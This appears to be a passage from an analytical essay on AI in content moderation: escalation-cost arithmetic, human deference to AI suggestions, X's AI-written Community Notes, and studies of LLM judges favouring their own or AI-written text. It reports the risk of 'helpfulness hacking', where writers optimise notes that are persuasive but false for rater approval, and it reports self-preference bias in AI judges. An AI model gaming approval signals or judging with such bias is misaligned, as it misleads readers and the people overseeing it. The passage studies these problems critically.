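Suppose a verdict has a probability q of being wrong, an uncaught error costs E, and a review costs R. If the platform accepts the verdict, its expected cost is q × E. If it sends the case to a reviewer who is always right, its cost is R. Review is therefore cheaper when

q × E > R, or q > R / E.

Bachar and colleagues set R / E at about 0.64, so a case is worth reviewing only if the model has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. This bar is surprisingly high because an error costs so little in their setting. They calculated R from reviewers' hourly pay and E from the customers that Zefr could expect to lose through uncaught mistakes. Their totals imply that an error costs somewhat less than a dollar.

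Errors on a social network can cost its users and the company far more. If a review cost 54 cents and an uncaught error cost $10, review would be worth its cost whenever the chance of error was above 5.4%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a fraction e of the cases they receive wrong, a review costs R + e × E, and the threshold rises to R / E + e. In the earlier study, Levi and colleagues found that Zefr's professional reviewers had an F1 of 0.98, against 0.86 to 0.91 for six language models. Reviewers that accurate would barely change the threshold. But their score came from a senior colleague checking a sample of their completed work, and people checking a decision may be inclined to agree with it. Escalated cases are also harder than average. If reviewers got 10% of them wrong, a case would need a 74% chance of error to be worth sending.

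### Recalculating the savings

For gpt-4o-mini on text, Bachar and colleagues report that accepting every verdict would cost $127, using the best simple measure $132, and using their second model only $38. Their formula is

cost = E × missed errors + (R − E) × caught errors + R × correct verdicts reviewed.

The first term charges for each error that the system misses. Catching an error already removes it from that term, but the second term subtracts E for it again. The formula would make sense as a comparison with accepting everything if it left out the first term. As an absolute cost, it should charge R, not R − E, for a caught error. Plain accounting is simpler:

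cost = E × missed errors + R × all cases reviewed.

The paper does not give the plain costs, but its published figures are enough to calculate them. The January version reports 150 errors in the test.

1. If 150 errors cost $127, one error costs $0.847. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or $0.542.
2. The second model sent 148 cases to reviewers, which cost 148 × $0.542 = $80.20.
3. The published formula can be rewritten as $38 = $0.847 × (missed − caught) + $80.20. The system must therefore have caught about 50 more errors than it missed. With 150 errors in total, it caught 100 and missed 50.
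4. The 50 missed errors cost $42.40. Adding the reviews gives about $123.

The same steps work for the best simple measure, which sent 331 cases to reviewers.

| | Second model | Best simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Published cost | $38 | $132 |
| Cases reviewed | 148 | 331 |
| Cost of reviews | $80.20 | $179.40 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 103 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 47 |
| Cost of missed errors | $42.40 | $39.80 |
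| Cost by plain accounting | $123 | $219 |

The second model thus saves about $4 compared with accepting every verdict, not $89. The simple measure costs $92 more than doing nothing.

The exact amounts are uncertain because the published numbers don't fully agree. In the conference version of May 2026, Bachar and colleagues give 135 errors instead of 150 but leave the costs unchanged. With 135 errors, the plain costs would be about $127 and $229, so the second model would save nothing. The accuracy scores in both versions fit 150 errors, with 105 caught and 45 missed, which would put the second model's cost at $118. In an appendix to the longer version, the cost for gpt-4o-mini falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178 as reviews become more expensive. If the system sends the same cases to review each time, a higher price per review can only raise the total, so at least one of those numbers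 is wrong.

The simple measure does so badly because, under the escalation rule, sending cases to reviewers breaks even only if 64% of them are errors. Fewer than 40% of the simple measure's cases were errors, compared with 64% to 71% of the second model's, which is roughly the break-even point.

The researchers also used their formula to choose the threshold. Because it counts the benefit of each caught error twice, it makes review look worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 32%, half the correct figure. A threshold chosen by counting the benefit once would send fewer cases to people and might save more than $4. The better ranking on text doesn't depend on the cost formula, so the method may still be worth using, particularly on platforms where errors are expensive.

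### Errors that never reach a person

Escalation can correct a mistake only if its score is low enough for the system to send it to a person. In the gpt-4o-mini text test, 45 to 50 of the 150 errors scored high enough for the system to accept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse on video. It made 45 errors, but only 20 of its verdicts went to people, so the system accepted at least 25 errors.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily expose these errors. All six models tested by Levi and colleagues classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco. None classified a video of someone in a furry costume telling a children's story as children's content. A platform that escalated cases only when its models disagreed would have accepted both mistakes.

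The second model has a similar limit because it learns from past errors. If a new slang term misleads the moderating model without affecting its probabilities, the second model can't detect the error. Lowering the threshold for review would catch some of these confident errors but require many more reviews, and a platform could estimate how many remain only by checking accepted verdicts at random.

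### What reviewers do when they see the model's verdict

The escalation rule depends on reviewers correcting the model when it is wrong. Reviewers often see the model's verdict and reasons along with the post, which can change their decision.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who were reporting illegal posts. Each participant viewed a feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision that applied. One group of 150 saw a single provision suggested by an AI, with a short reason. A second group saw arguments for and against several provisions. The third group had no AI help. In the two groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post, and the researchers planted an error in its advice on the other.

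| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Both groups faced the same wrong provision, so the gap of 28 percentage points comes from how the AI presented it. The arguments helped even though the researchers had made the ones for the wrong provision comparatively strong. The 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. People who saw the arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

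Participants were most easily misled when the AI suggested a provision close to the correct one, and least easily when it suggested an irrelevant one. This is a problem for escalation, because the errors that a good moderating model still makes will tend to be plausible.

These were ordinary users choosing between legal provisions, and professional moderators who know their policy may defer less. But the results show how much deference could matter to the escalation rule. If reviewers correct a share a of the model's wrong verdicts and spoil a share b of its right ones, review pays when

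q × a − (1 − q) × b > R / E.

With a single suggestion, a is 0.46, so a review would prevent only 0.46 of an error on average even if the model were certain to be wrong. At Zefr's ratio of 0.64, a review would never be worth its cost. With arguments for and against, a is 0.74 and b is 0.18, so a review would be worth its cost once the chance of error exceeded about 89%.

Deference can also distort the data a platform uses to judge its model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a study in which 410 paid annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. These majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's suggested themes when annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them,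 even when the screen said the suggestions came from an AI.

Some of that increase may be an improvement, since a suggestion can point out a theme the annotator overlooked. But it also made GPT-4 look much better. With the same answers, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

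A system like Zefr's would be vulnerable to this if it learned from its reviewers' decisions. Whenever a reviewer accepted a wrong verdict, the second model would record it as correct and become more likely to classify similar verdicts the same way. A platform could avoid this by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided. That might not slow reviewers down much, because Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who saw suggestions were no faster than those who worked alone.

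## X's Community Notes: AI writes and filters, people decide

X leaves the final decision on its fact-checks to people. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Language models have been writing notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 a single AI writer, run by X, produced more than half of the notes that the public saw. X also uses several models to pick which drafts volunteers get to rate, much as Zefr used a second model to pick which verdicts a person should check.

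### How a note wins approval

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. X accepts volunteers who have been active on the platform for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). They can rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

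If X simply averaged these ratings, a large political camp could publish any note it liked. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula that X uses instead:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to approve notes, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, comes from past ratings and roughly matches left and right in politics. The note's slant is f_n. The approval that these other terms don't explain is i_n, the note's helpfulness score.

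Suppose 80 raters lean one way (f_u = 1) and 20 lean the other way (f_u = −1), and μ + i_u is 0.4 for all of them. The larger group gives a partisan note 0.9 on average, and the smaller group gives it 0.1. The plain average is 0.74. But solving 0.4 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 and 0.4 + i_n − f_n = 0.1 gives a slant of 0.4 and a score of only 0.1. A note that both groups rate at 0.7 has a lower average but a score of 0.3. (The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and notes with few ratings feel this most.)

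A note with a high enough score becomes "Helpful" and appears under the post. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to be declared "Helpful" and at least 5 to be declared "Not Helpful", according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team. Most notes get neither verdict. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the share still waiting for more ratings at 88%.

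### Models may write, but only people may rate

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose that both models and people may write notes but only people may rate them. They argue that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, not who drafted it. When X announced AI-written notes in July 2025, it said that humans were "still in charge", according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. X labels these notes so that raters can identify them.

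Li and colleagues also warned that models might learn "helpfulness hacking", which means writing notes that are persuasive but false. They added that raters might get more notes than they can handle, human writers might lose interest, and notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style.

The principle covers only the rating, so models can still decide which notes people get to rate.

### From a user's request to a proposed note

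Before a new AI writer can publish, it submits notes that no volunteer sees, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small classifier that X trained on volunteers' past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

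That is a low bar, since about 80% of the notes in a random batch of Helpful notes would clear the upper mark and 5% would fall below the lower one. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process by the time of the paper, only five failed on ClaimOpinion, and 32 went on to publish notes. None of the checks compares a note's facts with its source, so a note could pass with a working link that doesn't support its claim.

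X's own writer, the Community Writer, then adds several filters that other operators don't have to use:

1. X gathers posts into four feeds, according to how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note, and the writer skips most of the others.
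2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, search the web and X and write up to three drafts each. One version has extra training on Community Notes data. Either can decline to write. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.
3. AI judges review the drafts. One is a version of Grok trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. If the post contains an image or video, a further judge looks at screenshots of the post and the cited pages to see whether they match.
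4. Drafts that pass go to the volunteers. Every minute, a simple statistical model looks at the ratings so far, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. It can do this after as few as three ratings.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for a post about 240,000 times and submitted one about 40,000 times, according to Miller and colleagues' figures, summed across feeds. Volunteers therefore saw nothing from five out of six attempts. About 3,600 of the submitted notes, or 9%, reached Helpful status.

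Some of the rejected drafts would presumably have succeeded too, but nobody knows how many, because they were never rated. The paper has no separate measurement of the judges that reject drafts, but its figures allow an estimate for the model that selects posts. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful, but only 55.8% were left after the model's selection. The model therefore dropped about a quarter of the posts in that feed where a note was clearly worth writing, although some of these may have come back later through a smaller feed. X could measure how many good drafts the judges reject by sending volunteers a small random sample of rejected drafts. The ratings could also be used to check whether Grok's judges favour Grok's writing, as AI judges may do with text from similar models.

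In a separate feature called Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, Grok writes a draft and volunteers suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that here too models screen the draft first, estimating its accuracy among other things. If a draft fails, the system can try again up to ten times. Retrying weakens the filter because it gives bad drafts more chances to pass. If a judge wrongly passed 10% of bad drafts and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad drafts got through would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice the errors are probably related, which would make the figure lower.

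People's suggestions improved these notes, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people and 14.1% of notes written by AI alone. De and colleagues point to a shortage of participants.

### A quota that rewards predicting the raters

X limits how many notes each AI writer can publish in a day. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate:

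h = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided)

X calculates h over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version ignores undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 300 × h |
| 5% to 10% | 15 + 700 × (h − 0.05) |
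| 10% to 15% | 50 + 3,000 × (h − 0.10) |
| 15% to 20% | 200 + 6,000 × (h − 0.15) |
| 20% or more | 500 |

For example, a writer with 12 Helpful notes, 2 Not Helpful notes and 86 undecided ones has a hit rate of 10% and can publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, it could publish 500. New writers start at 10 a day, and no writer can publish more than five times its recent daily average. If eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are Not Helpful, its limit drops to two a day.

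A writer with a 10% hit rate gains about 5 Helpful notes a day, after subtracting the Not Helpful ones, and a writer with a 20% hit rate gains about 100, so doubling the hit rate multiplies the output by about twenty. This protects volunteers from large numbers of bad notes and gives operators a strong reason to predict what raters will approve.

One way to do that is to avoid difficult subjects. DiResta, who has researched election rumours for years, describes running her own AI writer in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The bot was built for election claims but started writing about health because it needed to increase its output. Its notes on harmless topics, such as the causes of body odour, became Helpful, but its notes explaining that studies show COVID vaccines are safe got a very negative reception.

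### Comparing AI notes with human notes

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, and received 22% of the ratings. Per rating, it produced almost four times as many Helpful notes as all other writers combined: (52 / 22) / (48 / 78) = 3.8. Part of this difference comes from deleting notes that are going to fail, so that volunteers don't keep rating them. This saves volunteers time, but it doesn't mean that the notes themselves are four times as good.

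The best outside evidence comes from Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They built an AI writer that used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing, and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

At first sight the human notes did better, with 18.0% becoming Helpful against 13.1% of the AI notes. But the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write at any time. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for the AI), and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker tried several ways of correcting for this:

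| Notes compared | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| With at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| With at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| With at least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |
| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scored only by people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

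From the third row down, the differences are small enough to be chance. The figures in the last row are so low because few people rate every note on a post. When human and AI notes get similar exposure, the human lead disappears, but the AI isn't clearly ahead by this measure.

Raters also scored the AI's notes higher than human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Raters in the political centre found AI notes helpful 90% of the time and human notes 77%. On the left the figures were 80% and 68%, and on the right 73% and 67%. But when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71% of cases, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. I read this as a modest advantage for one carefully built AI writer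 over the average volunteer.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) reports a much larger one. R Street, a US think tank, uses the results to argue against European-style platform regulation. It studied 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and about 392,000 notes by people, written between September 2025 and March 2026. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became Helpful, against 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, the shares were 88.8% and 68.5%.

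The first pair of numbers mostly cover different posts. People write notes on anything, including obscure crypto scams, while the AI writes on posts that users have already flagged. In Li and Bakker's sample, where people and the AI wrote on many of the same posts, 18.0% of human notes became Helpful, twice R Street's figure for people. The choice of posts therefore probably explains much of the gap.

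The second pair leaves out every note without a verdict, about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human ones. R Street wanted to separate quality from the shortage of raters, but a note can also lack a verdict because one political side liked it and the other didn't, which is exactly the failure Community Notes is supposed to detect. The measure can also reverse a result. In Li and Bakker's full sample, human notes became Helpful more often, yet among notes with a verdict, 92% of AI notes and 81% of human notes were rated Helpful, because so few AI notes were declared Not Helpful.

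R Street also estimates that 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would yield 6,193 more Helpful notes if people rated them. This assumes that nearly all of them would reach a verdict. But in Li and Bakker's study, 70% of AI notes with at least 50 ratings had no verdict. If the same were true of R Street's notes, about 2,100 would become Helpful.

Deletion distorts success rates too. Suppose a writer publishes 100 notes, of which 10 become Helpful and 10 Not Helpful. Its success rate among notes with a verdict is 50%, and its hit rate is zero. If it instead deletes 8 of the 10 failures before they reach a verdict, its success rate rises to 83% (10 out of 12), even though its notes are no better. Its hit rate rises to 8%, because X still counts deleted notes in the total but no longer subtracts them as failures. Miller and colleagues account for this in their own comparison by counting deleted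 notes as low quality. DiResta also includes deleted notes, and finds that about 9% of all notes from X's accounts became Helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and worse than the rate for some of the most prolific people.

### Whether the notes are true

None of these figures measures accuracy. The most reassuring evidence on accuracy concerns notes written before the AI programme. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 98% of them accurate. Raters' approval seems to have been a good sign of accuracy then, at least on this subject. But few writers at the time were mass-producing notes with software trained to win approval.

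Most parts of the Community Writer now work towards that goal. It picks posts that are likely to get a Helpful note, trains one of its writing models on what people found helpful, chooses drafts by predicted approval, and deletes notes when approval looks unlikely. It also looks for evidence, the judge that compares screenshots can catch a note that misidentifies a photo, and raters can follow the links. Still, if raters share a blind spot, the system will learn it, much as Meta's models can learn mistakes that most reviewers make.

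No large study comparable to the COVID study has checked the accuracy of AI notes. Li and Bakker's evidence is indirect. Their AI cited sources that independent rating services consider somewhat more reliable than those people cited, and raters who were not fully satisfied with a note called it incorrect about as often when AI wrote it (24.0%) as when a person did (22.6%). R Street found that AI writers marked posts as containing manipulated media three times as often as people did. This doesn't show that AI has a natural advantage in detecting fakes, as R Street suggests, because some of those flags may be wrong. On posts about AI-generated content, Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over people.

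The known errors are individual cases. In October 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Other AI drafts seemed not to reflect that Donald Trump was president again, and raters rejected those too. The human check worked as intended in these cases, but a draft could still do damage before raters finished reviewing it.

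A more common problem is that AI notes correct things that don't need correcting. In R Street Institute's data, raters said the note was not needed in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One note accurately explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own AI writer, even though it had a step to catch satire.

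Raters also leave accurate notes unpublished. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts about it. About 2% had been rated Helpful when DiResta checked. Some of the others were probably duplicates or badly written, but she has seen raters vote down well-established facts that are inconvenient for their side. Better AI writing may help a little. R Street found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics were rated Helpful, against 5.7% of human ones, though again the two groups of notes were not all on the same posts.

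### Wider coverage from fewer hands

X's main argument for AI writers is that more posts get notes. Helpful notes per day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. They describe AI writing as an addition to human work.

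AI also seems to have replaced some of the notes people wrote. DiResta attributes 55% of Helpful notes in September 2026 to X's own accounts. If the total was 1.86 times its old level, everyone else produced 1.86 × 0.45 = 0.84 times as many Helpful notes as the whole programme had a year earlier. Helpful notes by people must therefore have fallen by at least 16%. This may be because the AI reached posts first, as it did on 60% of the posts where both it and other writers proposed notes. But human writers were also leaving before AI arrived. Of those who started in the first half of 2023, only 29% were still active two years later, according to the news site Indicator. Even so, readers now see far more notes than before, and they may not care who wrote them if the notes are accurate.

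A small number of writers have always produced a large share of the notes. In 2024 the top 1% wrote almost a third of all Helpful notes. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that an AI had become the most prolific contributor in November 2025. By May 2026 eight AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes. Indicator believed at the time that hobbyists and researchers ran them. That autumn, X's paper and code showed that X itself operated the accounts behind most of the published notes. Six of these accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

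Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator in May that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and pointed to the growing number of these notes on the platform. That number shows that raters approve many of them, but it also grows when X writes more. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, passes the same admission test as other operators' bots and has the same quotas. DiResta, whose own bot competes with it, replies that X can use Grok and search its own platform for free, while outsiders have to pay. Both can be right, because the rules are the same for everyone but few volunteers could afford to draft 240,000 notes a month.

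Requiring agreement between opposing sides gives some protection against a biased operator, because a slanted note should fail. It doesn't help with posts the operator ignores, since raters can't approve a note that nobody wrote. This gap matters more when the operator is the platform. For example, X's owner, Elon Musk, boosted the false story about Talarico. The notes are public, so outsiders could check whether X's writer covers Musk's posts as often as similar posts by other people.

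The volunteers' time is the other limit. AI does not seem to have overwhelmed them so far, as the share of notes stuck without enough ratings has stayed fairly stable for three years. R Street calculates that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each Helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes. But raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took them 6,900 hours.

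Professional fact-checkers have a stake in this too, because AI writers often cite their work. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) thought AI writers could support their work but not replace it.

R Street would go further and let AI models rate notes too, with their ratings clearly labeled and counted for less than people's. Several models could imitate raters with different politics. This would clear the queue, but the AI raters would be trained on the same past ratings as the models that write and filter the notes, so they would be likely to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which one AI argues against a note, another argues for it, and a person reads both arguments before rating. This would take longer per note, but in the German experiment with illegal posts, people who saw arguments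 for and against were much better at resisting wrong advice from an AI.

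## Experiments on whether AI judges favour AI-written text

X uses versions of Grok to judge notes that Grok drafted, so a tendency to favour its own writing would affect which notes volunteers see. A moderation model could likewise be more lenient towards posts it wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) note in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models now both write and judge material in areas from hiring to content moderation. Most experiments on this bias use tasks other than moderation, such as choosing between product descriptions or ranking answers to medical questions, and their results conflict.

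### Three reasons to choose AI text

An AI judge might keep choosing a model's text because it favours its own writing (self-preference), because it favours AI text whichever model wrote it (which researchers call AI–AI bias), or because the text is better.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each describe the same set of products. The models and a group of people then choose from the same pairs of descriptions, one written by an AI and one by a person. This table uses invented numbers to show how often each judge chose the AI description.

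| Description by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| Model B | 65% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 45% | 46% | 25% |

Judges A and C have the same self-preference, six percentage points, although judge A chooses its own model's text 86% of the time and judge C only 46%. These raw win rates make A look biased and C look fair because they also include two other effects. Every judge tends to choose model A's descriptions, and judge A chooses AI text slightly more often than the other judges do, whichever model wrote it.

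To separate them, average the three cells in which a model judges its own text (86, 66 and 46), which gives 66%. The other six AI cells average 60%. Each writer and each judge has the same weight in both averages, so good writing and a general leaning towards AI text cancel out. The remaining six points are the own-model premium. Written as a formula, each cell is

share = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + premium (own text only).

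The last column helps separate AI–AI bias from quality. When their own text was excluded, the AI judges chose AI descriptions 60% of the time, compared with 40% for people. The 20-point gap counts as bias if people's choices are the right standard of quality. That standard is reasonable for product descriptions, which are written for people, but less obvious for tasks that the models might judge better than people do.

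### Recognising and favouring one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. The models then compared pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. In one test they were asked to pick the better summary, and in another the one they had written.

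All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the rates at which they chose their own added up to more than 100%. They couldn't both be right about which summaries were better, so quality alone doesn't explain the result.

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles, both exceeded 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. The researchers suggested that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

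The judges were also unreliable. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, as most later studies do, but Llama 2 reversed its choice so often that its results provide little information about the text.

### AI descriptions against human ones

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour AI text over human text. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy. For products, the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, so both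 versions drew on the same facts.

Research assistants faced the same choices for text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without knowing who had written it. The percentages show how often each group chose the AI version.

| Text | Written by | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
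| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The AI judges strongly preferred the AI-written product descriptions, while people preferred the human-written ones. People also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference there may reflect quality. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first option would choose AI text exactly 50% of the time. Position bias therefore probably makes the models' preference look weaker than it is.

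In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argued that the judges might be responding to polished style rather than AI authorship. Human text, especially by amateurs, might be less polished even when its content is just as good. If models have learned what effective communication looks like, their preference might not be a prejudice.

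In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They had also defined bias as how much more the models prefer AI text than people do, so a style that appeals equally to both wouldn't count as bias. They accepted that style might be the cause, but argued that treating style as evidence about the product is still a mistake and harms people in the same way.

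The reply is convincing about what the experiment measures, but the human comparison is weak because only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of text. A larger group probably wouldn't close the 53-point gap on GPT-4's product descriptions, but it could change the gaps of 11 to 17 points on abstracts and films. Kulveit and colleagues agreed that the study needs repeating with more people.

### When the judge can't tell which answer is right

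Some later studies of self-preference looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and counted it as bias if the judge still chose its own. But a model that got a maths problem wrong may also struggle to grade it, and would then often choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competitor the same. Self-preference is then

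probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer.

On a test of general knowledge, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% when comparing them with better ones. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so self-preference accounted for only 19 of the 62 points. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 19% and other models' wrong answers 31%, so it was slightly biased against its own answers.

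Over 37,448 comparisons, an average of only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained after this control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The share that remained varied widely between models and tended to be higher for larger ones.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news summary experiment from 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own summary when it was the worse one than to choose another model's equally poor summary. This result is hard to reconcile with the original conclusion, but each sample contained only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were worse.

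Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias towards its own answers, at 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias against its own answers, at 23 points.

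These figures may still partly reflect differences in quality. The comparison group leaves out the judge's own answers, so it can't show whether other judges like those answers too. If most judges, including Claude, found Claude's answers a little worse than the answers' scores suggested, Claude would appear biased against itself.

### A shared taste for AI text

Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as writers and judges, so their data can also be used to measure self-preference. Żatuchin (2026) did this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applying the calculation from the invented table to 21,828 of the recorded choices.

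The own-model premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. The combined premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested how easily chance could produce this by shuffling which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the arrangements, including the real one, gave a premium at least as large. The writer's own model chose the writer's text more often than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

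The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, but it could easily have missed a premium of two or three. By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. On this evidence, the judges' preference is almost entirely a shared preference for AI text.

Position bias could have distorted individual results. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, but this rose to 83% when Żatuchin excluded the products where its choice depended on the order of the options. In the four cases where the records allowed a full check, this correction barely changed the average premium.

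Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a business interest in the answer. The underlying counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation. The bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Eight models ranking medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found clear self-preference in newer models tested on medicine. Eight models from four companies each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown without names and in random order.

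For every answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive number means a model placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did on average. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just for writing well. The average ranks below are calculated from the study's win rates and differences.

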